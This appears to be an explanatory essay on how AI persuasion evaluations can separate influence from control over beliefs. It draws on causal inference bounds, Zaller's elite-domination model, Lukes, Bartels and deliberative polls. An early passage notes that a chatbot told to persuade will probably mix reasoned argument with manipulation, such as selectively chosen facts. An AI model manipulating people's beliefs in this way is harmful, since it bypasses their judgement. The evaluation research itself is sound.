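# Influence and control over human beliefs: definitions and their measurement in AI persuasion evaluations

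## What a persuasion experiment measures

An AI persuasion evaluation is an experiment in which people talk with an AI system about a disputed question and researchers then ask them what they think. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The result is usually a difference in percentage points between people who had the conversation and people who did not. If the conversation changes someone's mind, the AI has at least influenced the belief. Whether it has also controlled the belief is a harder question, since teachers and newspapers influence beliefs all the time and hardly anyone would say that they control them.

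Here, a person believes a claim when they take it to be true, with more or less confidence. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a tax or a politician. In practice the two overlap. Someone who supports a proposal has an attitude towards it and normally also believes that it ought to pass, and a survey question about agreement measures both.

Influence, the broadest term, means making a difference of any size, by any means, to what a person believes. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) treat persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Some writers reserve "persuasion" for open, reasoned argument. Jones and Bergen also include manipulation (roughly, influence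 that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement), partly because a person or an AI instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both. They add that there may often be no clear line between the two, as when a speaker picks only the facts that help. If researchers tell a chatbot to persuade, their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of reasoned argument and manipulation.

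In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen says that an AI influences people when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This definition relies on a counterfactual, such as what the same person would have believed under a condition that did not occur. Influence is therefore different from a change in belief over time. A woman who supported a proposal on Monday and still supports it on Friday may have been influenced by a conversation on Wednesday, if without it a neighbour would have talked her out of her support. And a man who changes his mind during a conversation may have been about to change it anyway.

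### From one person to an average

Nobody can observe the same person both having a conversation and not having it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it.

One way to tell whether a conversation changed people's beliefs is to assume that certain things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up will conclude that the switch did it, because rooms do not normally light up unaided. The conclusion would be much shakier if the bulb had been flickering all evening. Researchers reason the same way when they ask people what they believe before and after a conversation and credit the change to the conversation. They need to assume that the answers would not have changed without the conversation, and that asking the question once did not alter the second answer. The first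 assumption is fairly safe over ten minutes, but not over a month, when the news could also change people's answers.

Holland's other approach estimates the average effect across many people instead of the effect on one person. Researchers randomly assign people to conditions, in practice with a random number generator. Because assignment does not depend on traits such as age, party or stubbornness, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The people who do not get the treatment form the comparison group, and researchers use their answers to estimate what the treated group would have said without it. The estimated average effect is the difference in mean belief between the two groups.

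A small piece of algebra carries the argument from persons to groups. Write YA for a person's belief under condition A (1 for believing, 0 for not believing) and YB for the same person's belief under condition B. Then

average of (YA − YB) = average of YA − average of YB.

The left side is the mean of individual effects that no one can observe. The right side contains only two averages, which researchers can estimate from two different groups of people.

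Gausen argues for running such trials with human participants, despite the expense, because cheaper tests mainly measure what the model writes. A test with a simulated user can find persuasive arguments in the output, but how well an argument works depends on who reads it, what they thought beforehand and the setting in which they read it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, researchers randomly assign people to four conditions and then ask whether they support a proposal.

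| Condition | Support for the proposal (invented) |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 50% |
| An AI argues for the proposal | 60% |
| An AI argues against the proposal | 45% |
| Thorough, balanced information | 58% |

Compared with no conversation, the conversation in favour has an average effect of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about four points either way. When participants answer on a scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers report the difference either in points or divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it easier to compare studies that use different scales.

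Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In the table, support of 60% is 10 percentage points higher than with no conversation, 15 points higher than with the conversation against the proposal, and 2 points higher than with balanced information. Each difference is a valid average effect, but they answer different questions. Much of the disagreement over control is about which comparison to make.

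The comparison also rests on two assumptions about the treatment that *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, sets out. The first is that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people get. This is probably safe to assume for strangers who take part online, but much less safe once a chatbot is in general use and people repeat its arguments to their friends, so an experiment with isolated participants may misstate the effect of wide use. The second is that the treatment comes in only one version. In the textbook's example, a heart transplant patient might survive if one surgeon operates and die if another does. A chatbot writes a new conversation for every participant, so "talking with the AI" covers thousands of different treatments, and the 10 points are an average over conversations as well as people.

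### Four types of person

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) observes that it may often be impossible to determine whether an attempt at influence succeeded, because a person's beliefs may not trace back to a single set of causes. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect of an attempt on a group, but it may still be impossible to tell whether the attempt changed a particular person's beliefs.

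*Causal Inference* describes a heart transplant given to an imaginary population of twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so its average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Of the remaining eight, four would die and four would survive either way. Similarly, a persuasion experiment that finds no average effect could have changed the minds of more than half its participants.

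The same bookkeeping works for beliefs. Take any two conditions, A and B, and let pA and pB be the shares of people who believe a claim under each. Everyone then belongs to one of four types:

- people who believe it under both conditions (share *b*)
- people who believe it under A but not under B (share *x*)
- people who believe it under B but not under A (share *y*)
- people who believe it under neither (share *n*)

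The four shares add up to 1, and the experiment measures two sums of them:

pA = *b* + *x*

pB = *b* + *y*

The share to find is *x*, the people who believe the claim because they got A and not B. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *x* = pA − pB + *y*. Since *y* cannot be negative, *x* is at least pA − pB, and since *x* cannot be negative either, it is at least zero. For the ceiling, everyone counted in *x* believes under A, so *x* is at most pA. Everyone counted in *x* also fails to believe under B, so *x* is at most 1 − pB. Putting these together:

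max(0, pA − pB) ≤ *x* ≤ min(pA, 1 − pB).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the same bounds by linear programming and show that they are sharp, meaning that no tighter bounds follow from pA and pB alone.

In the invented example, let A be the conversation in favour and B no conversation. The floor is 60% − 50% = 10%. The ceiling is the smaller of 60% and 50%, so 50%. Here are three populations that would all produce the same experimental result:

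| | Support either way | Support only after the conversation | Support only without it | Support neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest won over | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| In between | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Most won over | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

In the top row, the AI wins over a tenth of the population and puts nobody off. In the bottom row, it changes the answers of nine people in ten, and most of the changes cancel out. General knowledge about people makes the bottom row hard to believe, but the experiment does not rule it out. A larger sample would not rule it out either. It would make the estimates of 60% and 50% more precise, but the share of people won over could still be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

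The sorting also assumes that each person has one fixed answer under each condition. Someone whose answer would depend on their mood, or on the words the model happened to generate, belongs to no single type, and the shares then have to represent probabilities instead of proportions of people.

If we assume that nobody moves the opposite way, *y* is zero and the range for *x* narrows to a single value, pA − pB, which is 10% in the example. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and economists who study persuasion rely heavily on it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people a message moves among those not already convinced. Under monotonicity, this rate is the average effect divided by 1 − pB, which is 10 points out of a possible 50, or 20%. Without this assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, by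 the bounds in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025).

Jun and Lee think monotonicity is plausible for persuasive messages, since such messages push in one direction. They note that it excludes people who turn against a message out of distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion. One of the two applications in the same paper concerns such a backlash, in American newspapers after a Supreme Court ruling on vaccine mandates. The assumption looks somewhat doubtful for a chatbot that argues politics with a suspicious stranger, and where it fails, the 10% is only a lower bound. Monotonicity assumptions can also provide an upper bound. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) used them to re-examine televised presidential debates without relying on a randomised experiment, and found that even the upper bounds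 on the persuasive effect were modest.

The range matters most when the question is about one person. For a participant who talked with the AI and now supports the proposal, the probability that she would not have supported it without the conversation is *x* divided by pA, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity. In the example, it lies between 10/60 and 50/60 (roughly 17% and 83%). Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as their test of legal responsibility. The bounds provide a reason for this test, since an exposure that more than doubles the rate of an outcome more likely than not made the difference in any given case. The invented conversation multiplies support by 1.2, so these figures don't show whether the AI probably changed any particular supporter's mind.

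More information about the participants can narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. Suppose the researchers in the invented example also ask everyone beforehand, half support the proposal, and nobody in the comparison group changes their answer. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to conclude that people in the conversation group would also have kept their answers without the conversation, so every switch among them counts as an effect. If 24% of the initial non-supporters switch to support and 4% of the initial supporters switch away, support still ends at 60%, and the conversation has gained the support of 12% of all participants and lost that of 2%. The comparison group lets the researchers test whether answers would have stayed the same without the conversation, which they would have to assume in a before-and-after study with no comparison group. Real answers are less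 stable than this, and any changes in the comparison group widen the range again.

### Three definitions of control

If researchers knew everyone's type, they would know whom the AI influenced, meaning whose belief depended on the conversation. They would still need a definition of control to say whether the AI controlled any of those people.

On one definition, a persuader controls people's opinions to the extent that it leads them to opinions they would not hold if they had good information and analysis. The political scientist John Zaller calls this elite domination when elites do it to citizens. On this definition, results should be compared with the 58% in the example. On a second definition, control is the power to produce whichever belief the persuader chooses. The conversation against the proposal then matters as much as the one in favour, and the gap between their results is the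 steering range. On a third definition, control means bypassing people's judgement. Two conversations could have the same average effect of 10 points, and yet only one might count as control, because of how it changed people's minds.

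## Zaller's argument about elite domination of public opinion

The definition of control as a departure from well-informed opinion comes from *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992), a book about American surveys. It tries to explain how people get political information from elites and the mass media and turn it into the opinions they give to pollsters. Elites are people who deal with politics more or less full time, such as politicians, officials, journalists, policy experts and activists. Most of the book is about how they influence everyone else, but in the last chapter Zaller asks whether that influence amounts to domination. His answer was fairly reassuring, though twenty years later he withdrew part of the reasoning behind it.

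### How people come to state an opinion

Zaller called his explanation the Receive-Accept-Sample model. Its basic unit is the consideration, meaning any reason a person has for taking one side of an issue. The model rests on four axioms:

- Reception: the more attention people pay to an issue, the more likely they are to come across political messages about it and understand them.
- Resistance: people resist messages that conflict with their predispositions (their settled values and party loyalties), but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
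- Accessibility: considerations that people have thought about recently come to mind more easily.
- Response: people answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reproduces a fuller wording of the reception axiom, which adds that people get political messages mainly from elites and much less from one another.

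Zaller argues that most people do not have fully formed opinions. He gives the example of a man who wants public services but hates paying for them. If a pollster calls in the week his taxes are due, the man may say that the government should cut services. A few months later, just after seeing a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he may say the opposite.

Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose host does not vouch for them, gives the rule for such answers as

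probability of a liberal answer = L / (L + C),

where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in the person's mind. Someone with six liberal considerations and four conservative ones gives the liberal answer 60% of the time. If a campaign adds two more conservative considerations, the probability falls to 6/12, or 50%. She has not had a conversion, and she may well give the same answer as before, but the campaign has influenced her. Because her answer varies even when her circumstances do not, she fits none of the four types described earlier.

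People's answers to the same survey question vary a good deal over time. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), an essay for a symposium on the book, Zaller looks at about 1,350 Americans who answered the same question about government services in 1990 and 1992. About 54% gave the same or a similar answer both times, 17% moved a long way along the scale, 21% had an opinion in only one of the two years, and 7% had none in either. Zaller attributes much of this variation to ambivalence, while other political scientists attribute more of it to questions that measure opinions badly. He concedes that nobody is close to settling what people mean by their answers.

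### Who changes their mind

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach the person, who then has to accept it. Zaller multiplies the two probabilities:

probability of change = probability of reception × probability of acceptance given reception.

Political awareness (how much attention people pay to politics and how well they understand it) pulls these probabilities in opposite directions. Aware people receive more messages, and they are quicker to reject the ones that conflict with their predispositions. Suppose a message goes out to voters who are predisposed against it, with these invented probabilities:

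| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance given reception | Probability of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 |

Moderately politically aware people change their opinions most. The least aware would be easy to persuade but seldom hear the message, while the most aware hear it and reject it.

This ordering can change with the message. If a presidential campaign makes the message loud enough to raise reception to 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the probabilities of change become 0.56, 0.45 and 0.15, and the least aware move most. If the message instead stays at its original volume but carries no sign that it conflicts with anyone's values, everyone who receives it accepts it with probability 0.8. The probabilities of change are then 0.16, 0.48 and 0.72, and the most aware move most. Wikisum lists all three patterns among the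 book's findings. It gives presidential elections as the case of the very loud message and the early Vietnam War as a case where the most aware were the most open to influence.

The early Vietnam War is also Zaller's example of what happens when elites agree. In 1964 the Senate authorised the use of force by 88 votes to 2, and a liberal who followed the news closely would have heard very little to suggest that liberals should object. The model predicts that under such a consensus, support rises with awareness among both liberals and conservatives. When elites divide, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives each learn their own side's position, and their opinions diverge.

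In between, the model predicts that groups with different levels of awareness can move in opposite directions. For example, we can add to the table a quieter message from the opposing side that suits these voters' predispositions, with reception of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.6 in the low-, middle- and high-awareness groups and acceptance of 0.8 in each. It pushes 0.04, 0.12 and 0.48 of the three groups away from the original message. Roughly, the low and middle groups still shift towards the original message, by 0.12 and 0.18, but the high-awareness group now shifts away from it by 0.345. Zaller found this pattern among American liberals between 1964 and 1966, when moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war and highly informed liberals turned against it.

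Zaller regards the crossover as his clearest evidence that mass opinion depends on what elites are saying. Competing messages of different loudness would explain why well-informed liberals came to oppose the war while other liberals moved the opposite way during the same two years. If well-informed liberals had instead thought the war through and decided against it, that would explain only their own change. The inference is strongest in cases like this one, where the messages changed between repeated opinion surveys.

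In Zaller's model, well-informed people reject a message mostly because they recognise it as the other side's, and scrutiny plays little part. Awareness therefore protects them much better from the other party's messages than from their own party's. Zaller presents survey data on the American budget deficit, which was large under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it an important problem in 2007, under Bush, while Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under Obama. In both years the gap was widest among the best informed.

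### Dependence without domination

*Epilogue* (1992), the book's closing chapter, begins with the fear in the 1930s and 1940s that dictators could use newspapers, radio and film to control what whole populations thought. Early survey research found much smaller effects. But elites have a great deal of influence in Zaller's model, which again raises the question of whether they can control public opinion.

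For Zaller, elites dominate opinion when they lead citizens to hold views they would not hold if they had the best available information and analysis. Elites must therefore have produced the opinion, and it must differ from the one the same citizens would hold if they were well informed. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) cites this standard from Zaller's book as one of several definitions of manipulation.

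Suppose a man who knows nothing about bridges believes that the one on his way to work is safe because the engineers who inspected it say so. If he had trained as an engineer and inspected it himself, he would have reached the same conclusion, so the engineers do not dominate him by Zaller's definition. But they do control his belief if control means the power to produce a chosen belief, because he would also have believed them if they had said the bridge was unsafe.

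Evidence of dependence, including the Vietnam crossover, therefore cannot establish domination, because it shows what people believe when elites send different messages but not what they would believe if they knew what the experts know.

### Purple Land

Zaller invented a country called Purple Land to show how a whole public could depend on elites in this harmless way. Science-minded experts there work out policies, politicians take them up, and citizens follow the elites who share their general outlook. For this dependence to be harmless, the experts have to differ in their values, as citizens do, they have to compete so that mistakes come to light, and the press has to carry both sides.

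Following elites can be a short cut to informed opinion, both when experts agree and when they divide along ideological lines. Suppose that left-leaning and right-leaning experts all conclude that a dam is about to fail. Their differing values give them no common reason to say this, so the evidence probably persuaded them, and a citizen of either outlook who studied the dam would probably agree. Now suppose the left-leaning experts support a new tax to pay for repairs and the right-leaning experts oppose it. A citizen who follows the experts who share her outlook probably reaches the same view she would have reached through her own research.

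Without these conditions, citizens who take the short cut may not reach the opinions they would hold if they were fully informed. If all the experts lean the same way, their agreement may reflect their values rather than the evidence. If nobody gains by exposing errors, a shared error can last for years. If the press carries only one side, many citizens never hear from the experts they would have agreed with.

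Purple Land is less reassuring about less aware citizens than about attentive ones. The short cut works for people who can tell which experts share their outlook, and according to Zaller's own resistance axiom, the less aware often can't. In the table above, four in five of the least aware people who receive an uncongenial message accept it.

Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, reads Zaller's book as finding that the United States comes surprisingly close to "an idealized system of public information". She notes that Zaller also asks why the public should have any say if only specialists are competent to debate policy. She thinks the answer he found fully persuasive is that citizens provide a check on a government that goes astray. They would provide little check if they always followed their leaders.

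### What Zaller took back

In the 2012 essay, Zaller still defends the Receive-Accept-Sample model, but he says that Purple Land "has not stood the test of time". He accepts the criticism of Larry Bartels, another political scientist in the symposium, who argued that new party policies come less from science-minded experts than from interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians.

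Zaller supports this with the history of abortion. Some hospital doctors helped put the issue on the public agenda in the 1950s, but they were Catholics defending church doctrine, and science had little to do with it. Feminists later won a place in the Democratic Party and religious conservatives in the Republican Party, and each party then told its followers where it stood. Elites could still shape public opinion, but they were not the experts of Purple Land.

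The plan to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq fits the parable better, but it lacked much of the competition between experts that is an important part of the parable. The plan came from a circle of defence intellectuals who wrote papers, attended conferences and, according to the account Zaller relies on, deliberated honestly. However, they kept the Republican Party's rival foreign-policy experts out of their meetings and did not debate with liberal ones.

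These concessions do not change the definition of elite domination, but they remove a general reason to expect that following elites will lead people to informed opinions. Without Purple Land, anyone who wants to know whether elites dominate opinion on an issue has to examine that issue.

### Leaders who follow

Zaller's other large revision is that influence also runs from the public to politicians. Politicians often choose their messages by guessing what the public will accept, so the messages are endogenous, meaning they are partly a product of the opinion they are supposed to shape.

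Vietnam is again the main case. Zaller presents evidence that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both expected American involvement to fail, but also expected voters to punish them if South Vietnam fell to communism and the Republicans attacked them for it. In 1963 Kennedy told a friendly journalist that he could not give up the territory and then win re-election. Polls at the time did not show that the public was so deeply committed to Vietnam. Zaller explains the presidents' fear with latent opinion, the political scientist V. O. Key's term for the views that citizens will hold later, often at the next election, after events and the opposition's criticism have influenced them.

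Latent opinion can differ greatly from what polls record. In 1988, 18% of Americans said the United States should send troops if Saudi Arabia needed protection from Iran. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, more than 75% favoured sending them. Zaller doubts that people answering the earlier question could have predicted what they would think in a real crisis. His doubt is also a problem for studies that try to find out what people would believe under better conditions simply by asking them.

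Endogenous messages also bias estimates of elite influence. A president might want the public to adopt ten positions. A speech would shift opinion by 10 points on five of them and have no effect on the other five. If the president can predict these effects, he or she will give only the five effective speeches. Researchers who study those speeches will find an average effect of 10 points, although the average over all ten positions is 5. Each estimate is correct for its own speech, but together they overstate how much the president could shift opinion overall. Random assignment of messages removes the president's choice, but researchers can reintroduce the bias by testing only issues on which they expect opinion to shift.

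People also sometimes choose leaders who share their opinions. In one long-running study, abortion attitudes were almost as stable between 1982 and 1997 (a correlation of 0.59) as party identification (0.63). As the parties took opposite sides, some well-informed people who cared about abortion kept their view and changed party. In a survey taken afterwards, they would agree with their new party's leaders, even though those leaders had not changed their opinion on abortion.

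### Did attentive citizens think for themselves about Iraq?

Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus challenge the model more directly in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*. They argue that people can sometimes judge information without cues from party elites, and that opinion in the months before the Iraq war does not fit Zaller's predictions. Even some well-informed Republicans resisted a war that a Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress supported. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus suggest that these Republicans had learned from news reports how weak the case for war was.

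Zaller replies that elites were divided, since 61% of House Democrats voted against the war resolution, and that the model can accommodate Republican resistance once it includes traits such as age and attitudes to immigrants. He admits that this defence is weak, because with a single survey the model can fit so many patterns that fitting one explains little. He finds it plausible that news changes some minds but doubts that it changes many, noting that most Republicans kept supporting the war after its official justification had proved false.

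The dispute matters for the definition because an evaluator needs some way to establish what people's informed opinions would be. If facts seldom move partisans, giving them better information might leave their opinions about where they were, and the evaluator would find little domination. That result would reflect how people handle information as much as what elites had done to them.

### Opinions that people repeat but do not vote on

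The research that Zaller thinks most reduces the importance of his book also supports his model. In a 2012 book, Gabriel Lenz found what Zaller calls perhaps the most ironclad evidence so far that presidents and presidential candidates can lead their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues. But Lenz also found that these supporters gave their new opinions little weight when they voted.

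Zaller wonders whether such opinions are lip service. A voter who joined a party because of one issue may accept the rest of its programme in exchange for allies on that issue. He places these opinions somewhere between having no attitude and making a real demand. He also notes that Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so partisans may come to hold these opinions more deeply over time.

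If he is right, a survey can record a large elite influence on stated opinions even where elites have much less influence on anything people would act on. Elite domination of survey answers would therefore matter less than domination of beliefs.

### Hochschild's cases

Jennifer Hochschild, a political scientist at Harvard, asks when citizens ought to follow elites who broadly agree. She sorts American examples by whether citizens followed and whether they should have:

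| | They should have followed | They should not have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Most citizens followed | Civil rights laws; warnings about smoking | Eugenics; the Vietnam War; the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction |
| Most citizens did not follow | Global warming; evolution | Calls for President Clinton's removal; the origin of the Tea Party |

Hochschild uses "should" to mean that following elites would bring the country closer to a liberal democracy, in which all citizens have autonomy, dignity and a reasonable chance of a good life. She argues that the public should join an elite consensus when the evidence supports it and it is morally justified. She finds some cases, including Vietnam, hard to judge because the verdict depends so much on how things turned out.

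The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction seems to be her best candidate for elite domination in Zaller's sense. Support for an invasion rose in several series of polls just after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the government's evidence to the United Nations in February 2003. Around the time of the invasion, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed that the weapons existed, despite a widely publicised report by the UN inspector that they probably did not. Better information was available, and elites had led people away from it. Support for the war may not count as elite domination, because Republicans who went on supporting it after the claim was discredited might have supported it with good information from the start.

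Eugenics, which was respectable science in the first third of the twentieth century, shows how Hochschild's question differs from Zaller's. If "best available" means the best available at the time, a citizen who believed in eugenics may have held the same opinion that the leading experts would have given her. In that case she was badly wrong but not dominated in Zaller's sense. An evaluation that uses an informed baseline inherits the errors of whoever supplies the information, and it can't settle the moral half of Hochschild's rule.

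The share of Americans who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 49% in 2011, while the scientific evidence grew stronger. Public opinion was moving away from informed opinion, but that alone doesn't show domination, which requires that someone led people there. A gap between public and expert opinion can also come from inattention or from beliefs people already held.

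Zaller says he could not answer every critic, and he organises his essay by topic instead of by opponent. But he covers several of Hochschild's cases, including Vietnam and Iraq, and gives the public a larger role in those two than her table does. He says that leading Democrats supported war partly because they feared voters would punish them otherwise, and that most citizens did not want the Vietnam War. There was less to dispute about Clinton, since at least three-fifths of the public approved of his handling of the presidency throughout the scandal, and Zaller had written in 1998 that public and media opinion could move in opposite directions.

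### What a measurement would need

To test for domination in Zaller's sense, researchers must compare what people believe after the influence with an informed baseline, an estimate of what they would believe with good information and analysis. Druckman warns that this baseline is often ill-defined because someone has to decide what the best available information is. Researchers can estimate the baseline in several ways, each of which handles this problem differently.

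The choice of baseline can change which AI appears to dominate opinion. In the invented experiment with four conditions, the AI arguing for the proposal raised support by 10 points, leaving it only 2 points from the informed baseline of 58%. The AI arguing against the proposal lowered support by 5 points, leaving it 13 points from the informed baseline. On these average figures, the AI arguing against the proposal looks more like Zaller's dominating elite, even though it had the smaller effect.

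Researchers also need evidence on whether sources compete. In most framing experiments, people heard one side's framing of an issue or none. Chong and Druckman argue in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that this exaggerates how much framing matters in real politics. A participant alone with a chatbot is in a similar position, and is far more likely to receive the message than a voter who might never come across it.

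Researchers would need to know whether sources test their views against people who disagree, as well as how many sources there are. The defence intellectuals who planned for war in Iraq were numerous but did not test their views in this way. Agreement between two chatbots would be more informative if they had been free to disagree and someone stood to gain by showing that one of them was wrong. Researchers would also have to find out whether people hear the competing sources and can tell which ones share their values.

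## Control as departure from informed belief

Suppose two doctors recommend different new drugs, and each persuades the same number of patients that the drug works. The first doctor shows her patients every trial of her drug, most of which went well. The second doctor's drug worked in one trial and failed in three, and he mentions only the one that worked. Both doctors will have the same average effect in an experiment that compares their patients with people who saw no doctor. The difference appears only when the patients see all the trials, because many of the second doctor's patients will then change their minds.

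A belief can be defined as controlled when the person would drop it if well informed, which is how Zaller thinks of elite domination. The main argument for this definition is that the size of an effect cannot distinguish teaching from misleading. A chatbot that argues someone out of a conspiracy theory may change their beliefs a lot and leave them closer to an informed view, while a much smaller change can take someone further from one.

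The definition also relies on the person's own values, so nobody else has to decide that a belief is bad for her. If she would change her mind after seeing the evidence, she has grounds to complain herself. The definition covers people who were told nothing false and felt no pressure, such as the second doctor's patients, who may well be grateful to him.

### Lukes on power without conflict

Steven Lukes's *Power* (1974) focuses on people who do not object to their position. It argues that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising by shaping what people think and want. They may then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think it natural or ordained by God, so an observer who finds no grievances cannot conclude that they have freely agreed. Political scientists before Lukes had mostly looked for power in open conflict, by asking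 who got their way when officials made decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added that powerful people can also keep complaints off the agenda, but they still assumed that somebody had a complaint.

For Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Since people may not know their own interests, he refers to their "real interests", roughly what they would want if they were free to choose. If these clash with the interests of the powerful, there is a latent conflict, even if neither side notices it.

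Lukes and Zaller both judge influence by a counterfactual, but Lukes's account applies to desires as well as opinions. It also does not require anyone to intend the result, because institutions and habits can keep issues out of politics without anyone deciding that they should. *Lukes on power* (2010) points out that the second edition of Lukes's book describes "power as domination", which can work through unconscious mechanisms as well as open coercion.

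Critics object that an outsider then has to say what people's real interests are. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) describes this as exchanging one unequal relationship for another, and cites David West's complaint that Lukes's analysis seems to justify paternalism. Lukes answers that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Researchers can get such evidence from an informed baseline, by informing some people and asking them what they think. But this only partly answers the critics, because someone still has to choose the information.

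### Page and Shapiro on educating and misleading

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, contrast a society that educates its citizens with one whose leaders mislead them. They analysed many hundreds of American surveys going back to 1935. On 58% of the 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once, opinion changed by less than six percentage points. Larger shifts, like smaller ones, usually followed events or news reports, especially reports of what experts and commentators had said.

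Page and Shapiro conclude that the public as a whole responds sensibly to the information it gets. This makes bad information more worrying, since a public that responds sensibly to false reports will form opinions that do not serve its values. They think American officials have misled the public most often about foreign affairs, where the government controls more of the information.

Page and Shapiro define true preferences as the ones people would hold with full and accurate information, and admit that nobody can know what these are because nobody has such information. They would infer that opinion has departed from true preferences when people rely on information that is systematically false or misleading. This is easier to check than what people would prefer if fully informed, but it is weaker evidence, because misleading messages often fail to change opinions. They note that heavy publicity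 in the late 1970s and early 1980s did not turn Americans against social welfare programmes or arms control.

Zaller's definition is based on the best available information rather than full information, which makes an estimate possible. Shapiro (2017) later used a similar standard, saying that the quality of public opinion depends on leaders giving people truthful information based on the best available.

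### Simulating an informed public

There is also an argument that ignorance may do little harm. People can take cues from those they trust, and if their remaining mistakes are random, the mistakes will cancel out across millions of voters. Bartels, whose criticism of Purple Land Zaller later accepted, tested both ideas in *Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996), using surveys taken after six American presidential elections. His method works roughly as follows:

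1. Take a survey that records how people voted, their social characteristics and how much they know about politics.
2. Estimate how the vote varies with knowledge among people with similar characteristics.
3. Use this relationship to predict how each person would have voted with the highest level of knowledge and the same characteristics.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual votes.

Here is an invented example with equal numbers of renters and homeowners, in which support for a proposal changes steadily as information rises from 0 to 1:

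| | Support among the least informed | Support among the best informed | Average information | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 40% | 70% | 0.3 | 49% |
| Homeowners | 50% | 40% | 0.7 | 43% |

Actual support is 46%. In a simulation where everyone is as well informed as the best-informed people in their own group, it is 55%. The simulation changes only what people know and keeps the population's mix of renters and homeowners. Polling only the best-informed people would give a lower figure, because most of them are homeowners.

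Bartels found that the probability of an individual voting for a candidate differed from the simulated informed probability by about ten percentage points on average. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels says in the newspaper article *How smart is the American voter?* that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed choices and a coin flip.

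In 1998 Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that gaps in knowledge could distort collective opinion substantially, making the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were equally well informed. The evidence on elections is less settled. Researchers who later added turnout to Bartels's model found that more knowledge would mainly raise turnout, and that it would change few votes, with those changes largely canceling out.

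The simulation costs little because it can use existing surveys, but it assumes that an uninformed renter would come to think like informed renters if she learned what they know. Informed renters may differ from her in other ways, such as how much they care about politics or whom they talk to. A more serious problem for measuring elite domination is that, in Zaller's own model, attentive people pick up their party's messages more reliably than anyone else. If those messages are misleading, the simulation will spread the error to the whole population, and its estimate of informed opinion will include that error.

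### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll informs people instead of predicting what they would think if informed. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The organisers first poll a random, representative sample of citizens. They then give the participants balanced, carefully checked briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, the organisers repeat the original poll questions.

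Average opinion often changes substantially, and participants learn facts. On complex policy questions, the process can bring opposing parties closer together. The final answers estimate what the public would think if it had the time and help to consider the issue properly. The process fits Zaller's definition better than a simulation does, because participants hear from competing experts and keep their own values.

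The estimate still depends on the choice of briefing materials and experts. A confident speaker can also sway a small group, so changes in belief after the discussion may not come only from better information. And without a comparison group, as in any before-and-after study, researchers can't tell whether beliefs changed because of the poll or for some other reason.

### An informed arm

A third option is to add a condition to the persuasion experiment. The researchers write a balanced briefing, randomly assign some participants to read it instead of talking with the persuasive AI, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. The balanced-information condition in the invented experiment, where 58% supported the proposal, is an informed arm of this kind. Because assignment is random, the estimated effect of the briefing does not reflect differences between people who like to follow politics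 and people who don't. Both groups also come from the same population and answer in the same week.

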